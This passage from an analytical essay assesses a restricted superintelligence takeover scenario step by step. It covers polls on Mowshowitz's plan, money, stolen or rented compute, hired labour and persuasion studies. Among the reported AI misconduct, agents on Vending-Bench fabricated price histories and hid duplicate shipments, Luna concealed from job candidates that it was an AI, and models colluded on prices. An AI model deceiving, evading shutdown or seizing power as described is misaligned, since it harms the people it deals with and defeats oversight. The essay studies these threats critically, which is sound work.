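| 3. Accomplish things in the world | Working organisations | Managers and suppliers | Much the same as step 1 |
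| 4. Stop other superintelligences from existing | A lasting lead | AI companies and governments | 43.7% yes, 48.6% no |
| 5. Accumulate more power | Influence | Allies and officials | Substantially more doubt than at steps 1 to 3 |
| 6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 as needed | Scale | The same groups, in larger numbers | A sharp further rise in doubt |
| 7. Avoid a shutdown of the internet when people notice | Survival | Politicians, network operators, the public | Around 30% expected failure |
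| 8. Have its people take control | Government | Its proxies, and the police and soldiers who obey them | A modest majority expected success |
| 9. Do anything it wants, and automate infrastructure | Self-sufficiency | Engineers and builders, until they finish | Around 30% expected failure |
| 10. Kill everyone | Nothing that world power requires | Nobody | About a third expected people to survive |

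On the whole plan, 34.1 per cent thought the AI would be favoured to succeed and 49.1 per cent did not. The rest presumably only wanted to see the results. Excluding them, about 41 per cent thought the AI would be favoured on the whole plan, compared with 47 per cent on step 4 alone.

These figures are a poor guide to what people in general believe. The respondents were people who saw a thread by Mowshowitz, a blogger known for writing about AI risk, and chose to answer. He calls the sample biased himself. He thinks it is more useful for showing which steps people find hard, and that is probably right for step 4. He also noticed that people were not really answering the questions as he had asked them. At step 3 he had told them to assume that the AI already had money and hired workers, yet they doubted that step about as much as step 1. He concluded that some didn't believe a program could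 do anything by itself.

He also inferred that mostly the same 30 per cent rejected each step from 6 to 10. The answers must have overlapped heavily, because multiplying the acceptance rates as if the steps were independent would give the AI much worse odds than the final vote did. But he could not match one person's answers across the polls in the thread, so the 30 per cent may not be quite the same people each time.

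Step 4 deserved the doubt it got, because it includes no method for preventing rival systems. Mowshowitz says that the plan's success depends mostly on this step and that he more or less snuck it in. If the AI can't prevent rivals, they can fight back, which he considers a different scenario. Once it has prevented them, it can take as long as it likes over the rest of the plan. Presumably the AI would have to persuade governments to ban its competitors, or buy up or sabotage the companies that might build them, and each of these would need its own explanation.

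His own rules make the step harder, because human researchers can keep improving AI while his AI cannot improve itself. It may have many fast copies, but somebody else's next model could be cleverer than any of them. The AI would have to act before that model arrived, with few proxies and little money.

One contributor to the 2014 thread had proposed almost the opposite plan, in which the AI broadcasts its own design so that people around the world start to build similar systems with different goals. It then tells its original owners that only it can defeat the others, and that it will if they give it factories. Another participant replied that most AIs would hate this idea because it would fill the world with similar AIs working to make Bob rich or Bill a dictator. The proposer answered that the original would have a head start. That may be true, but the plan requires the AI to create the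 opponents that Mowshowitz's AI must prevent, and then to rely on frightened owners to take its side.

### Why hasn't a human done it?

Mowshowitz thinks step 5 follows almost automatically. He argues that an AI with money, staff and time would surely gain power, and could use each bit of power to get more. He was surprised that so many people objected to this step, and even more surprised that they objected to step 6, so he set out the objections he had heard.

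Some people doubted that thousands of copies could keep track of one another's work. He replied that companies and governments manage to coordinate, and that the copies should do it far better because they would be nearly identical and very fast. Even one copy could do the work of hundreds or thousands of bosses in an otherwise human organisation. This seems a good answer to that worry, but it doesn't make the humans in the organisation any more reliable.

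Others thought that people naturally gang up on anyone who becomes too powerful. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but says that more people work with power than against it. He thinks human rulers' power is limited mainly because they die, have a limited range of skills and can only be in one place at a time. People fairly often gather enough power to try to seize a country, and fairly often succeed, so an AI might take countries one after another. But the second country would have seen what happened to the first. Coups also normally begin with officers who already command troops, and an AI would have to recruit them.

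The hardest objection is that if the world were so easy to take over, some human would already have done it. Mowshowitz finds this puzzling too. He thinks the modern world is extremely vulnerable, and suggests that people don't exploit its weaknesses because they lack the skill, can't coordinate, fear retaliation and mostly wouldn't enjoy ruling the world anyway. One reader found this explanation inadequate, writing that a theory that predicts far more power grabs than anyone observes has "a giant gaping hole" in it, and that nobody should put much trust in what it implies about AI. The reader admitted that his or her own view of the world has the same hole.

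Another reader tried to fill the gap by listing the obstacles an ambitious person faces. Such a person has one body and 24 hours a day, many of them spent sleeping, cooking and keeping up with friends. Anyone who makes money is tempted to stop and enjoy it. Competitors begin to interfere, sometimes in secret. Allies who want power are the most likely to betray their leader, and many employees will take the money and do a bad job. A few people overcome all this and become billionaires or dictators. The reader argued that an AI with tireless, loyal copies of itself would find it much easier to take over the world.

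That explanation is plausible, but it only partly helps the AI. Copies solve the problems of time, temptation and disloyal partners. Because they have no hands, the AI would still need human employees, and it would have roughly as much trouble with bad employees and competitors as a human would.

A science-fiction novel that Mowshowitz discusses has a different way of dealing with disloyalty. A fairly stupid program recruits clever people by offering to protect and reward those who follow its instructions, and threatening to kill those who disobey or tell anyone. Nobody knows its ultimate goal. It can apparently detect lies, so it can tell whom to trust. Mowshowitz believes that quite a few people would accept the bargain. The reader who listed the human limitations doubted that pacts of this kind work among human conspirators, because somebody betrays the group anyway, and the police or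 a blackmailer turn up after the killing. The novel's bargain works largely because the program has a lie detector, which is speculative technology, and people willing to kill for it. A restricted scenario would have to explain how the program recruited the first of these people.

### Being noticed, and what comes after

Mowshowitz thinks an AI would not have to keep its plan secret, though many people assume that humanity would shut it down if the plan were discovered. He expects people to argue for a long time about whether to do so. Companies making money with the AI's help would want to keep it, and the AI would pay some commentators and join the debate itself. If people did eventually agree to act, they would find copies on computers all over the world and no central machine to switch off.

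The part about delay is easy to believe, but the part about failure assumes that the only choices are doing nothing and shutting down the entire internet, which is how he worded step 7. Governments have many measures in between, such as freezing bank accounts and inspecting large data centres. These might not destroy the AI, but they could deprive it of the money and speed the plan requires.

At step 8 the AI's people take control of governments, and at step 9 they use that control to automate the infrastructure. The AI gains world power, as defined here, somewhere between the two steps. A general strike could still defeat an AI that governed everywhere but needed human engineers. The killing comes last because the AI no longer needs those engineers after step 9.

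Step 10 adds nothing to the AI's power, but about a third of respondents resisted it. Some told him that people would hide in caves or bunkers. He answered that a few survivors would not change much if the AI controls the future. One reader suggested instead that an AI might keep people as labourers for 10,000 years. The reader argued that human bodies repair and reproduce themselves and can do almost any physical task, so they are cheaper and more flexible than any machine likely to exist soon. The AI might then never finish step 9, and would have to keep its workers obedient.

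### Four links

The adviser, the Omegas' company and Mowshowitz's AI all need the same four things to succeed, though they come by them in different orders.

- Resources, chiefly money and computing power. The company and Mowshowitz's AI earn these first. The adviser lets its clients grow rich, and asks only that somebody keep its servers running.
- Proxies to act in the physical world. The adviser's clients believe they are helping themselves, and the Omegas' employees believe they work for an ordinary company. Mowshowitz's AI hires people, and some of them must eventually be willing to seize a government for it.
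- Political control. The Omegas get it through news and elections, and Mowshowitz's AI gets it by putting its own people in charge. The adviser never really gets it, because its clients can stop listening.
- Survival of opposition, both from people who notice and from rival systems. The Omegas rely on secrecy and the protection of the law, and Mowshowitz's AI relies on its many copies and on preventing rivals. The adviser hopes that nobody will want to oppose it.

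The system can gain resources and proxies gradually, and if a film flops or a worker does a bad job, it can try again. A failed attempt to seize a government would set it back much more, because everyone would learn what it is after. The system also can't leave the fourth link until the end, because a court can freeze its money at step 1 and an employee can talk to a newspaper at step 2.

Of the three authors, only Mowshowitz includes a step in which the system stops depending on human labour. Until that happens, the adviser's hosts can unplug its servers, the Omegas can switch off Prometheus if they are still willing to, and the people who repair the machines can stop coming to work.

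## Money, computing power and hired labour

Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, commissioned a mural for it, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. A superintelligence without a body could also hire people to do physical work, using money it earned by selling information products such as software, translations or designs. In the Omega team scenario, the team's company does this on a large scale. A painter or van driver who knows what the job is and when the payment will arrive can do the work without knowing who is ultimately giving the orders.

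An AI is not a legal person, so it would need a company like the Omegas' to hold its money, and people have to register a company and answer for it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs, the start-up behind the Luna experiment, signed the lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card. An AI acting without its makers' help would have to find someone else to do this.

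That person could keep the money. Suppose a director earns $200,000 a year and looks after $10 million for an employer he has never met. He would gain fifty years' pay by emptying the account, and the system could hardly take him to court. It could only stop sending him profitable work. It might limit the damage by never trusting one person with more than $10 million, but it would then need 100,000 directors to hold a trillion dollars. Ordinary companies deal with dishonest directors through boards, auditors and courts. The system could use those too, but boards and auditors also tend to ask who controls the company.

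### Satoshi Nakamoto's fortune

In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, as evidence that an anonymous person can get rich online. Nakamoto posted the design for Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank, to a cryptography forum, accumulated bitcoins, and became a multibillionaire when other people started using them. Alexander calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do, since Nakamoto "wasn't even superintelligent".

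The case does show that strangers will adopt a valuable product from someone they cannot identify, at least when they don't need to trust its maker for it to work. Nakamoto discussed the software's development on another forum for a while and then disappeared. Morris (2014) reported in *Satoshi Nakamoto is the Anti-Steve Jobs* that the old account became active again only to deny that Nakamoto was a man named Dorian S. Nakamoto.

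Bitcoin's success does not set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve, just as a lottery winner turning a dollar into a hundred million does not show that a cleverer person could do at least as well. Others had tried to create digital money before Bitcoin, and many have since launched currencies that are now worthless. *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* recalls that even friendly cryptographers at first reacted very badly to the design, because it looked inefficient and its security guarantees were weak by their standards. A single case cannot settle whether a superintelligence would have seen what they missed or whether Bitcoin's success depended on accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

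Nakamoto also appears never to have spent the fortune, so nobody knows whether an anonymous owner could have turned those billions into buildings, computers and staff. Selling a large part of the holding would have pushed the price down, and exchanges that pay out dollars generally check their customers' identities. Inventing the currency did not bring lasting control over it either. *What Satoshi Did* argues that Bitcoin began with one architect but became a leaderless institution, like a natural language.

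### From a million to a trillion

If a system started with one million dollars, an amount a well-off professional might save, and doubled its money every quarter, it would have about a billion dollars after two and a half years and about a trillion after five. It could then be one of the richest owners in the world.

The arithmetic is right, but the last doubling is much harder than the first. The system has to make one million dollars in the first quarter, which many small businesses manage, and 500 billion in the last, which is between 1 and 2 per cent of what the world produces in three months. A method that works at the beginning, such as selling software to small firms, will run out of customers long before then, so the system has to keep finding larger markets.

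Companies rarely grow this fast, but it does happen. Anthropic has probably grown faster than any other company of its size. Sacra, a firm that researches company finances, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. That is slightly more than three doublings in ten months, nearly the pace in the example. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and must have passed $1 million a year in revenue some time after that, so its revenue has doubled at least 16 times in less than six years.

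A company can have high revenue and still accumulate little wealth. *Anthropic Reportedly Reaches Profitability as Claude Wins Over Businesses* (Curry, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, a margin of about 5 per cent. In the third quarter, according to Sacra, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Anthropic had investors, thousands of employees and a product that large companies were already eager to buy, while the system in the example would start with none of these.

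The outcome depends heavily on the growth rate, as some simple calculations show.

| Growth of the system's money | Time from $1 million to $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| Doubles every quarter | 5 years |
| Doubles every quarter before a 21 per cent tax on the gain | About 6 years |
| Grows 47 per cent a quarter, like Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | About 9 years |
| Doubles every year | 20 years |
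| Grows 10 per cent a year, a good return on shares | About 145 years |

The second row uses the US federal tax rate on company profits. The tax delays the system by only about a year, so taxes alone would not stop it. However, it would have to file accounts, and tax inspectors would probably take an interest in a company that nobody had heard of two years earlier.

Identity checks would matter most at the start, because a system without a person to front for it could not open a company account. Once it had a lawful company with real customers and directors, the checks would be routine unless the bank asked where the directors' instructions came from.

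Antitrust law hardly matters until a company is large, and by then it may be too slow. The United States sued Google in October 2020 for illegally maintaining its dominance of internet search, and a judge ruled against Google in August 2024. A fortune that doubled every quarter would have grown more than 30,000-fold in that time. Courts can act faster in an emergency, and regulators can block a large merger before it happens. But competition authorities mostly look for dominance of a particular market, so they might have only a weak case against a company with a trillion dollars spread over fifty industries.

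### What AI agents can earn now

The best evidence that AI can sell its work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

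A freelancer who disappointed nearly six clients in ten would soon be out of work, but an agent might do fairly well if it could tell which jobs it was good at and turn down the others. The index doesn't test whether agents can find clients, agree on a price or get paid.

Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, tested on a very small scale whether an AI could run a business. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, but it made so many mistakes that Anthropic concluded "we would not hire Claudius". In a second phase, with better software for keeping track of customers and new vending machines in New York and London, the weeks in which it lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic still said there was a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. *Wall Street Journal*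 reporters, who had their own machine, bankrupted it by persuading the agent to give away all its stock.

Andon Labs also simulates the business, which lets it compare models. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make money, despite dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 at the end of the simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the test.

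Growing from $500 to $15,515 in a year takes almost five doublings, which is faster than in the trillion-dollar example. But even the strong human strategy would yield only about seven doublings, because one machine can sell only so many snacks. Fast growth at this scale is therefore poor evidence that larger sums could grow at the same rate.

Some of the profit came from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers would eventually stop delivering or sue.

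The results are much worse when agents have to start a business from scratch. In the test behind Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the strongest current models each founded five real companies. They had $1,000 per company, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, but no human was allowed to help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing.

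The test was harsh, because few human founders make a profit in their first three days and the rules banned unsolicited messages to possible customers. It does not show that such businesses can never work. But the agents could not find customers even though they already had bank accounts, which a system on its own would find hard to get.

### Would rivals take the profit?

An economist would probably object that none of this can last. If one system can do excellent work cheaply, then similar systems with other owners can do it too, and they will undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of the computers. The *Make Me a Million-Bench* rules reflect this problem, since they required each business to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, so a client who knows a freelancer is only passing the work to it has little reason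 to pay the freelancer.

Vending-Bench gives a small measure of the effect. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, Andon Labs found that their final balances were lower than when each ran alone:

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

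Three competitors took a good part of the profit, but less than half. With three hundred machines on the same street, very little profit would presumably be left.

The models might agree to keep prices high instead. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three competing models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Human cartels often break down the same way. The three models in the September test didn't collude.

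A superintelligence would escape this competition only while it was well ahead. At the rate in the example, a one-year lead allows four doublings, which would turn one million dollars into 16 million, too little to buy a government. The system would need to stay ahead for five years to get all twenty doublings, but the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in only thirteen months. If other developers keep improving that quickly, the system has to start with much more than a million, grow much faster, or stop its rivals from catching up, which is as much a political task as a commercial one.

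The objection is weaker against a system that wants resources rather than profit. An unprofitable company may still rent enormous data centres, employ thousands of people and decide what they work on. Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter of 2026 but controlled far more computing power than most profitable companies. A superintelligence in charge of such a company would not need to own a trillion dollars, but it would need customers to keep paying and investors to keep covering the losses without demanding a new chief executive.

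### Buying or stealing computing power

The system would spend some of the money on computers, so that it could run more copies of itself or train better models. Current agents can already do this on a small scale without a person making the decisions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power to build a model for a particular job. The stronger agents reliably built better models when they had more to spend. In 28 per cent of attempts, the agent trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. These models do narrow jobs, such as producing screenshots, and $200 would not be enough to build a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra.

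A system with no money might steal computing power instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reported the strongest evidence so far that AI could break into well-protected networks. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building with a security firm's help. It had good defences and, unlike earlier simulations, no weakness planted for the models to find.

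GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168 (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). No model had managed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April.

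The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A superintelligence with hostile aims would have no safeguards to get round, so switching them off matters less here than it does for the public. The missing security team matters more, because an intruder who wants computing power has to stay in the system, whereas one who wants a document can leave once he has it. The longer intrusion uses electricity and slows down other people's work, which a security team could notice.

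Stolen computers may also be less useful than they seem. In the discussion of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, one participant pointed out that a million servers scattered around the globe can share only very simple problems, because the parts of most calculations have to exchange results constantly. Large AI models run on specialised chips with fast connections between them, and the owners of those chips know their value and tend to guard them.

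*What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?* (Grace, 2016) estimates how many minds a superintelligence could run if it stole all the world's computing hardware. It divides the hardware's total computing power by estimates of the human brain's. With the middle estimate for the brain, the hardware could have run between about a hundred and a thousand minds, roughly the staff that a few hundred million dollars a year could employ. There is far more hardware now. If the total had grown by 86 per cent a year since then, the fastest rate Grace considered and one she thought implausible over the long run, it would be about 500 times larger and could run between about 50,000 and 500,000 minds.

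That would be a very large company, but not obviously a world government. The calculation is extremely rough. The brain estimates she used differ by a factor of about a trillion, and it assumes that AI uses hardware about as efficiently as a brain does. Still, it suggests that stealing computing power may not be enough for a system to gain world power. Renting computers is slower, but their owner has a reason to keep them running.

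### People who work for an AI

AI agents have already hired people. Andon Labs' agents run a café in Stockholm as well as Luna's shop. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the agent in charge of the café hired a barista: it advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers. Luna recruited two full-time workers in much the same way. According to daily.dev, it did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job. So an AI can find people to act on its behalf, and at least some people will go through part of a job application without knowing that an AI is hiring them.

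The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a system acting alone. Joining an established company after an interview with an unusual manager is much less risky than working for a voice on the telephone. The co-founder Lukas Petersson seems to have gone too far when he told a Fortune conference, as Lichtenberg reported, that the businesses had no human decision-makers. In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, people at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

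Luna is not yet good at running a shop either. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, and about five months after the shop opened it had $60,000 left. The articles that Slashdot quotes say that the shop has hardly any customers and that Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asks an employee to pick it up. The same employee sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor empty, but he calls Luna a "decent manager". *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. The baristas displayed its stranger purchases on a shelf for customers.

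A superintelligence would presumably not make these mistakes for long. But they arise partly because the agents cannot see or touch the shop they manage, and greater intelligence only partly makes up for that. The agents rely on photographs, sales records and what the staff choose to tell them. Good employees help a great deal by correcting a distant manager's errors without being asked, but they do so using their own judgement, which may also lead them to disobey.

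How useful hired labour is to the system depends on what it asks people to do. In the 2014 discussion, a sceptic argued that an AI chief executive could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists to mass-produce nerve gas. Another participant replied that an AI running a company like Google could buy robot manufacturers without giving any reason, and that the press would probably make up plausible reasons for it. Both points seem right. Employees and journalists are used to companies making odd purchases, so money can buy a great deal of work whose purpose the workers never learn. Money is much less useful when the order itself makes the purpose obvious, as it would to soldiers told to arrest a cabinet.

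## Persuasion short of mind control

People sometimes do things for a cause that they would never do for wages. Followers of prophets and demagogues have given away their savings, left their families and gone to war, often for a leader they had never met. A superintelligence that could inspire such loyalty would need much less money, and it might even find soldiers willing to arrest a cabinet. It would have to win followers over with words, and under the rules of the restricted scenario any of them could refuse.

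### Prophets and demagogues

Alexander argues from a human precedent here too, as he did with Nakamoto's fortune. In *Superintelligence FAQ* he calls Hitler a lower bound on how bad superintelligent persuaders could be. The founders of religions seem to strengthen the argument, since Jesus and Muhammad began without armies and their followers now number in the billions. If humans could do that by talking, a more persuasive speaker should do at least as well.

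This follows only if Hitler's speeches were the main cause of his rise, and German election results suggest that they weren't. The Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. Hitler had been a well-known speaker since the early 1920s, and his speaking can't have improved enough in four years to explain a fourteenfold increase. Between those elections, the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work.

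As in Nakamoto's case, the argument leaves out the failures. Many people have announced a new religion or a national awakening and convinced only a few neighbours, and some were probably excellent speakers.

The winners also had bodies and local ties. Muhammad's first followers included his wife, a young cousin and a close friend, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, started with his parents and brothers. These people had known each man for years and could judge whether he was sincere. Later followers could watch him go to prison or face a mob for his beliefs. A purely intellectual system has no family and can't visibly suffer for anything, so it would have to earn trust some other way.

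Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a prophet has one life and usually one message, while a system can make many attempts at once. If one would-be prophet in 10,000 wins a mass following, a system that ran 10,000 preachers under different names would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. It could also drop a failing doctrine, which a human prophet can hardly do without looking like a fraud.

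However, the 63 per cent figure holds only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. If success requires a depression or a lost war, all 10,000 preachers will fail without one. If conditions are right, they will compete with one another and with human demagogues for the same followers. And once a newspaper showed that one popular preacher was a machine, the followers of the others would start asking to meet theirs in person.

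### Stephen Hawking's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) used a different comparison to reach the opposite conclusion in his talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*. Stephen Hawking was one of the most brilliant people alive, but he could not talk an unwilling cat into its carrier, even if he devoted his career to feline motivation instead of physics. Cegłowski expected listeners to complain that the example exploits Hawking's disability. He answered that a new AI would also have no body and would "have to talk to people to get what it wants". He added that even the able-bodied Einstein would have had to use force on his cat, and that intelligence is little help in such a fight.

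But humans, unlike cats, share a language with the system. Hawking could not tell the cat that the vet would make it feel better, promise it fish tomorrow, or threaten to sell its basket. A person can understand such explanations, promises and threats. Hawking could also have asked another person to pick the cat up, and a system with no body would have to get anything physical done the same way.

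Cegłowski's deeper worry was that a mind far above ours might be no more able to "think like a human" than people are to think like cats. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers his complaint that nobody can define intelligence by pointing out that some abilities are very general. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines must have evolved for quite different problems. That gives some reason to expect that a system could learn to understand humans without resembling them. Current language models give a better reason, since they learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and can already persuade people.

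But a shared language also helps the people the system is trying to persuade. People who have been tricked can complain, compare notes and write newspaper articles, while a cat tricked into a carrier has no way to warn the next cat. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a system could be, and experiments are a better guide.

### Tailored arguments

Unlike a preacher addressing a crowd, an AI can write a different argument for each listener. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes it more persuasive. Each of the 900 participants debated a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

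With these details, GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds of moving a participant towards its side than a human opponent without them, with a wide margin of error of 26 to 161 per cent. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the details, GPT-4 showed no clear advantage, and human debaters gained nothing measurable from having them.

This is weaker evidence for tailoring than it first appeared. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, and Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in an *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this comparison. The correct P value is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

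A much larger study found that tailoring helps very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some tests the model received the participant's own explanation of their view, and in others the researchers trained it on personal data. Tailoring added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added as much as one point. The sort of information a marketing firm holds seems to be almost useless for this purpose, though a system that had read ten years of someone's private messages might do better.

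### Paid persuaders and champion debaters

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with humans who were paid for successful persuasion. In many earlier comparisons, the human persuaders had no particular reason to try hard. The main experiment had 1,242 participants, some of whom answered ten two-choice quiz questions while a human or Claude argued for one of the answers, sometimes the wrong one. Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the humans did, especially when it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70 per cent right, but those paired with Claude got only 55 per cent right when it argued for the wrong answer, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

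Claude's lead over the human persuaders, however, began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with every question. After a quiz taker remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, Claude's success rate with that person was about 60 per cent instead of 73. Human persuaders showed no such decline. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat humans overall. The quiz had only ten questions, but the result suggests that a system that needed its followers for years would be unwise to tell them lies they could check.

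*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far, four experiments in which AI and human experts tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but lost to the AI by 4.6 points. Forty-three of them practised against the same AI and tried again, and lost by 4.1. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, lost by 5.9.

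| What the researchers measured | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers that followed the persuader, when the persuader was right | 88.6% | 85.1% (paid participants) |
| The same, when the persuader was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% (paid participants) |
| Shift in opinion on a British policy, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 8.3 points (champion debaters) |
| What remained of the shift 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points (all human persuaders) |
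| Extra charitable giving from a £1 bonus | 21.3p | 6.6p (professional canvassers) |

None of the individual human persuaders in the experiments was clearly better than the AI, and it is now hard to argue that the AI seemed persuasive only because the humans were lazy or untrained. But the experiments used only text, and they did not test politicians, salespeople or anyone the listener already knew and trusted.

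### Thirty-seven facts in a quarter of an hour

The AI seems to have won mostly by writing faster. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached ones. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

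The 2025 study had already pointed to the same explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to use techniques that psychologists recommend, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

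Many of the facts were wrong. Only 62 per cent of the claims made by the newest version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since one model told to make things up said more false things but persuaded no better. In the experiments with debaters, listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so mistakes made in haste did little to weaken a persuader's case.

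The truth doesn't have much of a natural advantage either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, while arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Large changes were more often towards disbelief, with 16 per cent of people moving at least 40 points that way and 7 per cent moving as far towards belief.

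The new beliefs were also easy to remove. When a model later corrected the false claims, average belief fell below its starting level. In a later experiment, one participant was 49 per cent sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, 99 per cent sure after talking to GPT-4o, and 10 per cent sure after the correction. Someone whose convictions can change that much in a single session is not a reliable follower. But the researchers knew who had heard the lies and told them the claims were false, while a real system's targets might never hear a correction.

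If AI persuades mainly by volume, much greater intelligence may add less than the prophet argument assumes. Even if a superintelligence wrote a thousand times faster than current models, people could not read any faster than they do now. It could still choose its facts better and talk to millions of people at once. Reaching that many people might well matter more than being slightly more convincing to each of them.

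Larger models are somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points. At that rate, adding another 20 points would take more than a trillion times as much computing power. Extending the trend that far is unreliable, and a superintelligence might find methods that no current model uses. Still, AI has improved much more slowly at persuasion than at freelance work.

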